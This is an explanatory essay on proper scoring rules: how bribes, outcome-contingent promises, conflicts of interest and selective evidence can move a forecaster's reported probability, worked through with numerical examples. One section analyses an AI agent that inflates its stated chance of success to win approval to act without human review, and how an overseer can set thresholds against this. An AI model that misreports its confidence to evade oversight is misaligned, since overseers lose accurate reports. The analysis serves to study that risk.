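# How far a persuasive agent can shift a judge's belief under proper scoring rules

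## What a proper scoring rule pays for, and two ways to move a report

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. For example, someone who wants to know the chance of rain tomorrow might ask a forecaster for a probability and pay more the closer it turns out to be to the outcome. The rule is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they really hold, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected payment. The idea comes from meteorology. Brier observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster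 could not game. Economists now use such rules to elicit beliefs, and the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus grade their contributors with the two best-known ones.

The *judge* is any forecaster who states a probability and earns a payment for accuracy, whether a juror, an analyst, a trader or a piece of software. A single event either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The judge holds a probability p that it will happen, the *belief*, and states a probability q, the *report*. The *persuader* is an agent who wants q to be higher or lower than it otherwise would be. The *shift* is the distance between the judge's report and the report the judge would have made without the persuader. How large a shift the persuader can get depends a good deal on whether the persuader changes q directly or by changing p.

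### How evidence changes a belief

The judge's belief before hearing the persuader is the *prior*, and the belief afterwards is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is false. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in someone who has it. The prior odds are 1 to 999. A positive test multiplies them by ten, giving 10 to 999, or a probability just under 1%. A second positive test of the same quality would bring the odds to 100 to 999, about 9%, but only if the two tests err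 independently. Neyman points out that if a false positive on one makes a false positive on the other more likely, a patient who treats them as independent evidence will update too far.

When evidence comes through a persuader, the judge should use the likelihood ratio for hearing the message, which may differ from the ratio for the fact it reports. Suppose a clinic would announce a positive test whatever the result. The announcement is then equally likely whether the patient is ill or healthy, so its likelihood ratio is one and the posterior equals the prior. A *naive judge*, who assumes the speaker is impartial, multiplies the odds by ten anyway. An *aware judge* allows for the speaker's motives and stays at 0.1%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly but use different likelihoods.

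### Payments that fail and payments that work

A payment that looks fair can easily elicit the wrong number. Roth (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules*, starts with a dollar for correctly naming the winner of an election. A gambler who puts candidate A at 51% and one who puts A at 99% both answer "A", so the payer cannot tell their beliefs apart. Roth then asks for a probability q and pays q dollars if A wins and 1 − q if A loses. A judge with belief 0.7 who reports 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Reporting 1 earns 0.70 on average, so the judge exaggerates. This contract pays a dollar minus the absolute error, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) use as their example of an improper score.

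Squaring the error repairs it. The *Brier score*, written as a reward, is

S(q, y) = −(y − q)²

and the *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to whatever happened: ln q if the event occurs, ln(1 − q) if it does not. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. A judge with belief p who reports q expects

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

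Only the squared term contains q, and it costs nothing at q = p and something everywhere else.

Both scores are zero at best and otherwise negative, which looks odd for a payment but does no harm. Adding a constant, or multiplying by any positive number, keeps a proper rule proper, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. The multiplier is the *stakes*, written β: at β = $1,000, a Brier loss of 0.09 is a loss of $90. (Many authors, Neyman among them, sum the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles every Brier figure given here.)

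All of this assumes that the judge wants to maximize expected payment. A risk-averse judge will move a Brier report towards one half to make the two possible payments more similar. A payer who knows the judge's attitude to risk can adjust the payments to cancel this effect, but that attitude is hard to know in practice.

### Savage's convex function and the cost of a misreport

The two scores belong to a large family, and one plot describes them all. For a fixed report q, the judge's expected score plotted against the belief p is a straight line, since it equals p times one number plus (1 − p) times another. Each possible report has its own line. An honest report earns the highest expected score available at each belief, so the honest judge's expected score, G(p), is the upper edge of all these lines. That edge is a convex curve, which means it bends upwards and every tangent lies on or below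 it.

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the construction also runs backwards. Every proper scoring rule comes from some convex function G, through

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′ is the slope, and a strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule. In the picture, draw the tangent to G at the report q. Its height at the right-hand edge is the payment if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the payment if it does not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, supply the rigorous version, with one technical condition: payments must be finite, except that a judge who gave zero probability to what then happened may lose an infinite amount. Under the log score that judge does.

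For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At p = 0.4, G is −0.24 and its slope is −0.2, so the tangent there reaches −0.36 at p = 1 and −0.16 at p = 0. These values are −(0.6)² and −(0.4)², the Brier payments for a report of 0.4 when the event happens and when it doesn't.

A judge who believes p but reports q collects the height of the tangent at p instead of the height of the curve. The gap between them is the *Bregman divergence*,

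D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q),

which is the expected score a judge with belief p loses by reporting q. Take a judge who believes 0.7 and reports 0.4. Under the Brier score, honesty has an expected score of −0.21 and the misreport −0.30, a loss of 0.09. Under the log score the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), about 0.18.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the event happens | −(1 − q)² | ln q |
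| Payment if it does not | −q² | ln(1 − q) |
| G(p) | −p(1 − p) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| D(p, q) | (p − q)² | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) |
| Belief 0.7, report 0.4 | 0.09 | about 0.18 |
| Belief 0.01, report 0.001 | 0.000081 | about 0.014 |

The bottom row matters to a persuader who wants a small risk to look negligible. The two scores have no common unit, so penalties are comparable only within a column. Under the Brier score, the penalty for calling a 1% risk 0.1% is about 1,100 times smaller than the penalty for calling 70% 40%. Under the log score, it is about 13 times smaller. For Neyman and Roughgarden, choosing between the rules is a value judgment about how much such small differences matter, and a payer who picks the log score has decided that 0.01 and 0.001 are quite different forecasts.

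For most rules, the expected loss from misreporting also changes when the belief and the report are swapped. Under the log score, a judge who believes 0.4 and reports 0.7 loses about 0.19, slightly more than one who believes 0.7 and reports 0.4. Under the Brier score, the two losses are equal.

### Moving the report and moving the belief

A persuader who wants a report of 0.4 from a judge who believes 0.7 can try to get the judge to *misreport*, which means writing down 0.4 while still believing 0.7. The obvious way is to offer a bribe. The judge knows that misreporting lowers the expected payment by β × D(0.7, 0.4) and will want at least that much in return, so the scoring rule discourages misreporting as intended.

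The persuader can also try to *change the belief*. If the judge hears something that moves their belief from 0.7 to 0.4, reporting 0.4 now maximizes their expected payment. Still reporting 0.7 would lower that expected payment by 0.09 under the Brier score. The same incentive that discouraged the judge from misreporting in exchange for a bribe now encourages them to report the new belief.

Neyman lists several readings of the Bregman divergence, and together they explain why payment for accuracy affects the two routes so differently. D(0.7, 0.4) is the loss a judge expects from believing 0.7 and reporting 0.4. It is also the gain a judge expects from reporting the new belief instead of the old one after new information has raised the belief from 0.4 to 0.7. And if the true chance is 0.7 but the judge believes and reports 0.4, it is the judge's average loss. The bribed judge and the deceived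 judge therefore both lose 0.09 on average, but only the bribed judge expects the loss, so it can deter only that judge. The deceived judge expects to lose nothing by reporting 0.4.

Paying the judge for accuracy is therefore a good safeguard against the judge reporting something they don't believe, but it does little to stop them from believing something false. *Proper Scoring Rules* treats honesty and accuracy as separate exercises. A forecaster can report honestly and still be inaccurate indefinitely.

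Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, when a judge observes X before reporting, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the best policy on average is to report the true probability of the event *given X*, whatever X turns out to be. If X is a persuader's message, the best policy takes full account of how the persuader chose it. This is the aware judge's policy, so the naive judge will earn less on average. The theorem does not close the gap, because it identifies the best policy without giving the judge a way to find it. A judge who does not know how the persuader picks messages cannot compute the probability given X, and a higher β does not provide that knowledge.

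Paying for accuracy can still help indirectly. Scores accumulate, and a judge who compares them with other people's may notice that trusting a certain adviser lowers their own. This can be slow because misled judges sometimes score better by chance. If the true chance is 0.7 in a run of independent events, a judge misled into reporting 0.4 still gets a better Brier score than an accurate judge in the three cases out of ten where the event fails to occur. It takes close to forty events before the average gap between their scores is two standard errors from zero. A single verdict or one-off election provides no such record.

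Higher stakes can also make checking worth its cost. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, calculate the value of information to a judge who has not yet seen it as the average of G over the possible posteriors, minus G at the prior. Because G is convex, this value is never negative. Suppose that the judge's prior is 0.4 and that a check would move it to 0.7 or to 0.1 with equal probability. Under the Brier score the check is worth 0.09β, so at β = $1,000 the judge should be willing to spend up to $90 on it. Checking is a defence against a persuader when a check exists and the judge can afford it. But the judge also has a reason to listen to the persuader, because the persuader's message is information too, and a judge who trusts it expects to profit from hearing it.

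### What the persuader can spend

Every persuader has a limit, or *budget*, which can be measured in different units. Money is the natural way to buy a misreport, and the Bregman divergence gives the price per unit of stakes. A persuader can also use money to change beliefs, for instance by paying for research or for trades that other people will read as informed.

The remaining kinds act on the belief. A persuader may have a limited number of messages, such as turns in a debate or replies in a conversation. A persuader may also have limited evidence, such as ten studies of which four are favourable, and some freedom over which to show. Or the limit may be on information, measured in bits. The number of bits a message carries about the event is the average amount by which it reduces the judge's uncertainty about that event, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the log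 score uses base-two logarithms, a judge who updates correctly expects listening to the message to improve the score by exactly that number.

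## Paying the judge to misreport

The simplest bribe is a fixed sum, B, in return for a particular report q. Since the misreport costs a judge with belief p an expected β × D(p, q), a judge who cares only about money accepts only when

β × D(p, q) ≤ B.

Under the Brier score, D(p, q) is (p − q)², so a bribe of B can shift the report by at most √(B/β). At stakes of β = $100, a $4 bribe can shift it by at most √0.04 = 0.20. A judge who believes 0.5 would accept $4 to report any number from 0.3 to 0.7, but would refuse to report anything outside that range.

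The log score takes one more step, because its penalty depends on where p and q lie as well as on the distance between them. The gap between G and its tangent at q, which D(p, q) measures, opens faster where G bends more sharply. The second derivative G″ measures the bend. If G″ is at least λ everywhere, then D(p, q) is at least (λ/2)(p − q)², which gives a bound for any such rule:

shift ≤ √(2B/(λβ)).

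For the Brier score, G″ is always 2, so the formula gives √(B/β). For the log score, G″ is 1/(p(1 − p)). Its smallest value is 4, at p = 0.5, so the bound is √(B/(2β)), or about 0.14 for the same $4 and $100.

That smaller number doesn't make the log score safer. A payer who halved β under the log score would be back to a bound of 0.20. The difference that no rescaling removes is in how the price varies with the belief. These are the smallest bribes that work at β = $100:

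| Belief and requested report | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | $4.00 | $8.72 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | $9.00 | $18.38 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | under 1 cent | $1.41 |
| 0.01 to 0 | 1 cent | no finite sum |

Under the Brier score, a judge who believes a risk is 1% will report it as zero for a one-cent bribe. Under the log score, no bribe is large enough to get a report of zero, because the judge's loss would be infinite if the event happened. This protection is limited, though, since a $4 bribe still buys a report of about 1 in 15,000.

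Under the Brier score, the shift a persuader can buy grows with the square root of the bribe, so small distortions are very cheap. A shift of 0.01 costs a cent, 0.20 costs $4 and 0.50 costs $25. Whoever pays the judge under the scoring rule has to quadruple the stakes to halve the shift that a given bribe can buy.

These figures are all upper limits. Judges with scruples, or with a reputation to lose, will shift their reports less for the same money, and a judge who knows how much the persuader stands to gain may hold out for more. The persuader can also waste money by not knowing the judge's belief. For example, an offer of $4 for "any report below 0.5" would also pay a judge who was already going to report 0.4. The calculation also assumes that the persuader can't influence the recorded outcome.

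### Paying for each point of the report

A fixed offer has a threshold. A judge who believes 0.5 and hears an offer of one dollar for a report of 0.7 simply refuses. The threshold disappears if the persuader pays in proportion to the report, at a rate of c per unit, so that a report of q earns c × q. Under the Brier score the judge now maximizes

cq − β(q − p)²,

and the best report is p + c/2β, unless that exceeds 1. With c = $4 and β = $100, the judge reports 0.02 too high.

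Any positive c, however small, shifts the judge's report. The expected score peaks at the honest report and is almost flat nearby, so a small move away barely lowers the score, while the bribe grows at a steady rate from the same point. Raising β sharpens the peak and makes the shift smaller, but never zero.

A proportional bribe wastes the persuader's money. A judge who believes 0.5 reports 0.52 and collects $2.08, but $2.00 of that is for the 0.5 they would have reported for free. A fixed payment of four cents would have bought the same shift. The proportional bribe is also easy to undo if it becomes known. Every Brier judge shifts by the same 0.02, except those already near 1, so a reader who knows c and β can subtract it. Under the log score, the shift is roughly c × p(1 − p)/β, which is 0.01 at even odds and approaches zero as the judge nears certainty.

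### Promises that depend on the outcome

A fixed bribe costs the persuader exactly what the judge receives. But when the payment depends on the event and they disagree about its probability, the persuader's expected cost differs from the judge's expected gain.

Suppose a company's owner knows that a merger has fallen through but wants an analyst, who is the judge here, to keep calling it likely. The analyst believes the merger has a probability of 0.5. The owner promises to pay $8 *if the merger happens*, in exchange for a report of 0.7. The promise is worth $4 to the analyst, just enough to cover the expected Brier loss at β = $100, while the owner expects to pay nothing.

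The analyst has in effect accepted an even-money bet from someone who already knows whether the merger will go through. If it does, the better score and the $8 leave the analyst $24 better off than an honest report would have. If it fails, the Brier loss is $49 instead of $25 and the analyst doesn't receive the $8, so the analyst is $24 worse off.

The same advantage exists in weaker form whenever the persuader is better informed. Let s be the persuader's own probability for the event. A promise that costs the persuader B on average pays B/s if the event happens, and a judge who believes p values it at (p/s) × B. Under the Brier score, the largest shift becomes √(pB/(sβ)). If the owner thought the merger had a 10% chance, the $8 promise would cost 80 cents on average and still produce a shift of 0.20. As s falls to zero, the only limit on the shift is the largest promise the judge would find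 credible. A persuader who thinks the event more likely than the judge does can use the opposite promise, payable if the event fails to happen. An estimate of how far a bribe could move a judge should therefore be based on what the persuader could promise, which may be far more than the persuader expects to pay.

This works only on a judge who learns nothing from the offer, and an offer like this is quite informative. An aware judge considers how likely the owner would be to make it if the merger were going ahead, and how likely if it had collapsed. Suppose the analyst thinks the owner would certainly make the offer after a collapse, but only one time in four otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds of the merger fall from even to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. The promise is now worth only $1.60 to the analyst, while a report of 0.7 would cost $25, so the analyst refuses and reports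 0.2. Even if the owner would settle for less, $1.60 covers a shift of only about 0.13, to a report of 0.33. That is well below the 0.5 the owner would have got by keeping quiet.

In the extreme case, only someone certain of the collapse would make the offer, so the analyst's belief drops to zero and the promise becomes worthless. A fixed bribe can also lower the analyst's belief, though by less, because someone who pays cash for a higher probability may well lack the evidence that would raise it without payment.

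The judge needs some idea of what the persuader knows. If the owner is as ignorant as the analyst, the offer has a likelihood ratio near one and costs the owner the full $4 on average. The analyst can't use higher stakes to work out which kind of owner this is.

### Judges with a stake in the decision

A judge can have a reason to misreport even if nobody pays it to. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who earns a score for accuracy but also cares about the decision that will be based on the forecast. In the paper's example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then chooses between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor books it.

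Put numbers on this: the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain reaches 0.5, the kickback is $4 and the forecaster's Brier stakes are $100. A forecaster who believes anything from 0.3 up to 0.5 will report 0.5, and all others will be honest. The kickback is a fixed bribe for a report of 0.5 or more. (A trader whose other holdings gain when a market price rises has the same kind of motive.)

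Boutilier's remedy is for the mayor to cancel the kickback by paying a proper score minus the forecaster's stake in whichever venue gets the booking. Boutilier proves that honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy if and only if the payment has this form. The mayor can promise to make the right deduction afterwards without announcing the 0.5 threshold beforehand. Keeping the threshold secret without the deduction reduces the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it, since the forecaster can still guess.

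The remedy requires the mayor to know the stake. If the mayor knows each stake only to within a range of width δ and always deducts, say, the bottom of the range, Boutilier shows that the forecaster gains at most δ by misreporting. The misreport itself is at most √(2δ/m), where m is the minimum curvature of the forecaster's total payoff. With stakes of β, m is λβ, so this is the bribe bound with δ in place of B. Disclosure therefore helps, because only the undisclosed part of the stake works as a bribe. A mayor who knows that the kickback is between $3 and $5 and deducts $3 leaves up to $2 in place, enough for a shift of 0.14.

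An expert facing a large deduction may prefer to give no forecast, and the payer may have to raise the fee by as much as the largest difference that any decision makes to the expert. Boutilier advises looking for experts whose interests are small or already match the payer's. But a bounded misreport does limited damage, because it changes the decision only when the belief is close to the threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the venues.

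### Many experts and a briber who counts the cost

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a decision that varies continuously and draws on several experts. They call theirs the first formal treatment of the problem, though Boutilier had analysed the single-expert case. In their example, a city wants to spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $100 million times the average probability that n experts give to a severe flood. The slope of the decision, ℓ, is how much spending would rise if that average went from 0 to 1, here $100 million.

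In their work, β instead means the total budget for paying all the experts. Each expert also gains or loses some amount for every dollar the city spends, perhaps because the expert has ties to a builder or owns land by the sea. γ caps the sum of the absolute values of these amounts. If γ = 0.01, the experts' outside interests add up to at most one cent per dollar of spending.

Their main negative result covers every combination of a strictly proper payment rule and a rule for turning reports into spending. For each combination there are beliefs and interests that push spending away from its target by at least the order of

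(γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

leaving out constants and a factor that is logarithmic in n. A positive γ therefore always leaves some manipulation, whatever the budget.

The formula follows from one expert's incentives under the payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues propose. In the flood example, the rule is a quadratic score, and an expert who believes q and reports r expects to lose (β/6n)(r − q)². Each unit of change in the report moves spending by ℓ/n. If the expert earns C for each dollar spent, the most profitable misreport is 3Cℓ/β, by the same reasoning as for a bribe paid by the point. The number of experts cancels because dividing the budget among more people reduces each one's accuracy payment and influence in the same proportion. Adding up the interests and averaging the reports gives a total distortion of 3(γ/β) × ℓ²/n when all the experts gain from moving spending in the same direction.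 With a $5 million budget, 20 experts and γ = 0.01, that is $3 million of extra barriers. The slope ℓ is squared because a steeper decision makes lying more rewarding and also magnifies the effect of each lie.

Adding experts therefore helps as long as γ stays fixed. If every new expert has an interest of the same size and direction, γ grows in proportion to n and the benefit disappears. According to the paper, spreading a fixed budget over more experts also gives each one less reason to work on the forecast.

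When the decision isn't a linear function of the probability, the *adaptive-payment mechanism* spreads half of the incentive for accuracy evenly over all possible reports and places the other half where the decision is most sensitive. If the city's spending responds only to probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, misreports in that range become more costly. For a family of piecewise-linear decisions, this mechanism achieves the lower bound up to the logarithmic factor, so no other payment rule could do much better. But if spending jumps by some amount d at a threshold, some beliefs near the threshold will always lead to an error of at least d/16, however large the budget and however small the outside interest.

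The result is more hopeful for a *rational briber*, who pays only if the bribe brings in more than it costs. Let v be the briber's profit per dollar of spending. A construction company that makes 5% on the barriers has v = 0.05, and it can promise each expert a share of whatever the city spends. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that with the adaptive-payment mechanism, the company pays no bribes and every expert is honest once β/v exceeds a threshold of order ℓ²/n. In the flood example, a budget of $100 million divided by n is enough. That is an impractical $100 million for one expert, but $5 million for 20 experts and $1 million for 100.

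To see why the company gives up, suppose it promises 20 experts 1% of the spending, split among them, and all of them believe a flood is practically impossible. Each raises their report by 0.03, and spending goes from $30 million to $33 million. The company earns an extra $150,000 but owes $330,000 in bribes. Most of the bribe rewards spending that would have happened anyway. Paying a judge by the point wastes money in the same way.

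The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the form of the bribe, and the figures would be very different if a company could see the individual reports and pay a fixed sum for each. Under the same payment rule, moving all 20 reports by 0.03 costs each expert $37.50, or $750 in total, for the same $150,000 of profit. An offer of about $42,000 per expert, or roughly $833,000 in total, would be enough to buy a report of 1 from all of them, whatever they believed. If their honest average was 0.2, the company would gain $4 million. More experts don't help, since the total price of moving everyone by the same amount is β/6 times the square of the shift for any n. Using the formula for 100 experts and a $1 million budget would make these fixed bribes five times cheaper.

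Keeping reports confidential would be a sensible precaution, because the company couldn't check whether the judge had misreported. But the company could still offer the judge a share of only the spending above what it expected, which would remove much of the waste that protects the city.

### Approval as the bribe

One party can be both judge and persuader. Before an AI agent can act without human review, it may have to state the probability that its action will succeed. Its training rewards both accurate probabilities and getting permission. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this situation with a model credited to Boutilier. It assumes the overseer can only choose which reports to approve, and can't change the score or deduct anything from it.

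Let β, usually called the stakes, be the weight the agent places on its score, and let γ be the value it places on approval. Approving an action is better for the overseer than sending it to a human when the probability of success is above a break-even value, p_min. If a success is worth 2, a failure −3 and human review 0, then p_min = 0.6.

Take γ/β = 0.04, as if approval were worth $4 to an agent with stakes of $100. Under the Brier score the agent will inflate its report by up to 0.20 to get approved. An overseer who approves every report of 0.6 or more will thus let through agents whose real chance of success is only 0.4. The solution is to raise the bar to the *reserve*, r0, at which the inflation costs the break-even agent exactly what approval is worth:

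D(p_min, r0) = γ/β.

Here (r0 − 0.6)² = 0.04, so r0 = 0.8. An agent that believes 0.65 has to overstate by 0.15 to reach 0.8, which lowers its expected score by 0.0225β. Approval is worth 0.04β, so it reports 0.8 and gets permission. An agent that believes 0.55 would have to overstate by 0.25 and lose 0.0625β, so it reports 0.55 honestly and goes to review. Agents with beliefs above 0.8 report honestly and pass. The overseer approves exactly the agents with beliefs above 0.6, as it would if it knew their beliefs, although every agent between 0.6 and 0.8 has exaggerated.

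Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth more than the break-even agent would lose by claiming certainty. The overseer doesn't need to know how common good and bad proposals are. Under the log score, the reserve in this example is about 0.73. With the Brier score and p_min = 0.6, the method fails once γ/β exceeds 0.16, because the break-even agent then gains more from approval than it loses by reporting 1. The overseer can still put the cutoff in the right place by approving reports of 1 only some of the time. At γ/β = 0.32 that would be half the time, so the overseer would turn away half of the agents it would like to approve.

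The overseer doesn't need a hard cutoff and could instead approve at random, with a probability that rises steeply enough with the report. Suppose the approval probability is (r − 0.6)²/0.04 for reports between 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 25% at 0.7, and 1 for higher reports. As the report rises, the expected reward then grows exactly as fast as the break-even agent's expected loss in score, so that agent is indifferent among all reports in the range. An agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 loses less score for each further increase and reports 0.8, while one with a belief below 0.6 loses more and reports its true belief. Any rising rule that lies on or below this curve and reaches 1 at 0.8 separates the agents equally well. The rule with the smallest maximum slope is a straight line from 0 at 0.7 to 1 at 0.8, which has a slope of 10. In general, the minimum slope under the Brier score is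 2/(r0 − p_min). Under the log score, this example needs a slope of 16.6.

A gentler rule makes errors on both sides of the break-even point. If the chance of approval rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.6 to certainty at 0.8, a slope of 5, an agent that believes 0.58 reports 0.68 and gets approval 40% of the time. An agent that believes 0.65 reports 0.75 and gets approval only 75% of the time. A slope just below the minimum does little harm, however, because the overseer's loss under the best available rule shrinks roughly with the cube of the shortfall. Halving the shortfall cuts the loss by a factor of about eight.

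A sharp cutoff works here because the overseer knows γ/β exactly and builds the distortion into the bar. Wüthrich and colleagues found that no budget protects a decision with a jump, but their city has to cope with any outside interests up to γ and can't correct for a distortion whose size it doesn't know. If the overseer assumed a ratio of 0.04 but the true ratio were 0.09, a bar of 0.8 would admit agents down to 0.5. If the true ratio were 0.01, the same bar would reject everyone below 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the overseer may have to estimate this ratio, which is a product of the agent's training. Their model also covers only a single decision with one probability and two outcomes, whereas a working agent reports on many things repeatedly.

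The overseer also cannot easily check the ratio by watching results. The number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ², so detecting an inflation of 0.02 takes a hundred times as many outcomes as detecting one of 0.20. Boutilier's deduction would restore honest reports if the overseer could charge the agent γ for each approval. But the overseer would need to know γ, the approvals would not change, and an agent without money of its own may be unable to pay.

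Good approvals are enough only if nobody else uses the reported number. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician reads, and the same problem arises when somebody averages several inflated forecasts or uses one to set an insurance premium. Agents with beliefs anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 all report 0.8, so a reader can't correct the report by subtracting a constant, as they could if the bribe were paid by the point.

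## A prosecutor who chooses what the judge will learn

A persuader can change the judge's belief without bribing or lying, by deciding what evidence the judge gets to see. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow call this *Bayesian persuasion*. The persuader chooses in advance a rule for what the evidence will reveal. The judge knows the rule, and the persuader cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica (2019) restricts the term to audiences who understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally, so the judge here is by definition an aware judge.

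### The trial

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge agree that the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report everything the investigation finds. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

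Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that comes up positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test positive, along with 30 of the 70 innocent. A positive result therefore means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60 of the 100 are convicted. Convicting after a positive result is still the judge's best verdict, even though the judge knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions.

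Now let the judge state a probability and earn a Brier score, with the court convicting whenever the report reaches 0.5. An honest judge with belief p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at the prior. With the test, the judge reports 0.5 with chance 0.6 and 0 with chance 0.4, so the expected loss is

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15.

The prosecutor cared only about convictions but still made the judge's reports more accurate.

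The judge in the original example, who earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, gains nothing from the same test. Acquitting everyone gives 70 right verdicts in 100, and so does following the test (30 guilty defendants convicted and 40 innocent ones acquitted). The Brier judge gains because 0 is a better forecast than 0.3 for the 40 who test negative, even though the court would have acquitted them anyway, and 0.5 is a better one for the 60 who test positive.

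### Why the average report stays at the prior

The judge's average belief, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average equals the prior under every rule the prosecutor could choose, because each product is the probability that the result appears *and* the defendant is guilty, and those probabilities must add up to the overall probability of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so for any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, some rule the prosecutor could choose produces it. The prosecutor can therefore choose how the judge's beliefs spread around the prior, but can't change their average.

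Therefore, no persuader can move an aware judge's average report. A prosecutor who sometimes raises the report must at other times lower it enough to compensate.

The average here includes guilty and innocent defendants in the proportions that the judge expects. Within each group, the average report moves only towards the truth. If V is the average squared shift, the judge's average report is p + V/p for guilty defendants and p − V/(1 − p) for innocent ones. In the trial V is 0.06, so the test raises the average report on the guilty from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers the average report on the innocent to about 0.21. A prosecutor can raise the reports on some innocent defendants, but cannot raise the average report for all innocent defendants.

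### How often the report can reach a threshold

The fixed average also limits how often the judge can reach a high report. If the report is t or more with chance x, those cases alone contribute at least x × t to the average, so

chance of reaching t ≤ p/t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the limit is 0.6, which the prosecutor's test achieves. If the court demanded a probability of 0.9, the limit would be one third, only slightly more than the 30% the prosecutor would get by revealing everything. If a persuader wants a low report, the probability of getting a report of t or less is at most (1 − p)/(1 − t), so a defence lawyer who needs a report of 0.1 or less can succeed with at most 78% of defendants.

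The limit for innocent defendants is tighter. Moving the judge from 0.3 to 0.5 requires evidence that multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3. Evidence that multiplies the odds by at least k must be at least k times as common among the guilty as among the innocent, so it can turn up for at most 1/k of the innocent. At most 3 in 7 innocent defendants can therefore reach 0.5. Reaching 0.9 requires a factor of 21, so at most 1 in 21 innocent defendants can get there. Raising the standard of proof protects the innocent far more than raising the judge's stakes would, since an aware judge already reports honestly.

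The prosecutor's best test for a court that demands a 0.9 probability of guilt is positive for all of the guilty and 1 in 21 of the innocent. The table compares it with the other tests at a prior of 0.3. The judge's average report is 0.3 in every row. The average shift is above zero because it measures the size of each move, whether up or down.

| What the judge learns | Resulting beliefs | Average shift | Expected Brier loss | Information (nats) |
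|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 always | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Best test for a 0.5 threshold | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| Best test for a 0.9 threshold | 0.9 (33%) or 0 (67%) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| The truth | 1 (30%) or 0 (70%) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.61 |

A *nat* is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The bottom row shows the most any persuader can achieve on average. Revealing the truth shifts the judge's belief by an average of 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

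### Why more messages do not buy more movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that there is a fixed limit on how much an aware judge's belief can move in total, on average, however many messages the persuader sends. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is also the honest judge's expected Brier loss. On average, the movement equals the fall in uncertainty.

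The proof takes one step at a time. If the belief goes from p to a random new value q that averages p, then

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²,

and p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q) comes to the same thing. Adding up the steps gives the total. Since uncertainty can't fall below zero, the expected total movement is at most p(1 − p), and it reaches that figure if the judge eventually learns the truth.

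In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

In the trial, the test uses up 0.06 of the 0.21 available, leaving an average of 0.15 for anything the judge hears later. The total allowance is the same whether the prosecutor sends one message or a hundred. It is an average, so a single case can exceed it, but rarely by much. Starting from 0.5, where the allowance is 0.25, there is less than a 5% chance that an aware judge's belief will have a total movement above 5.

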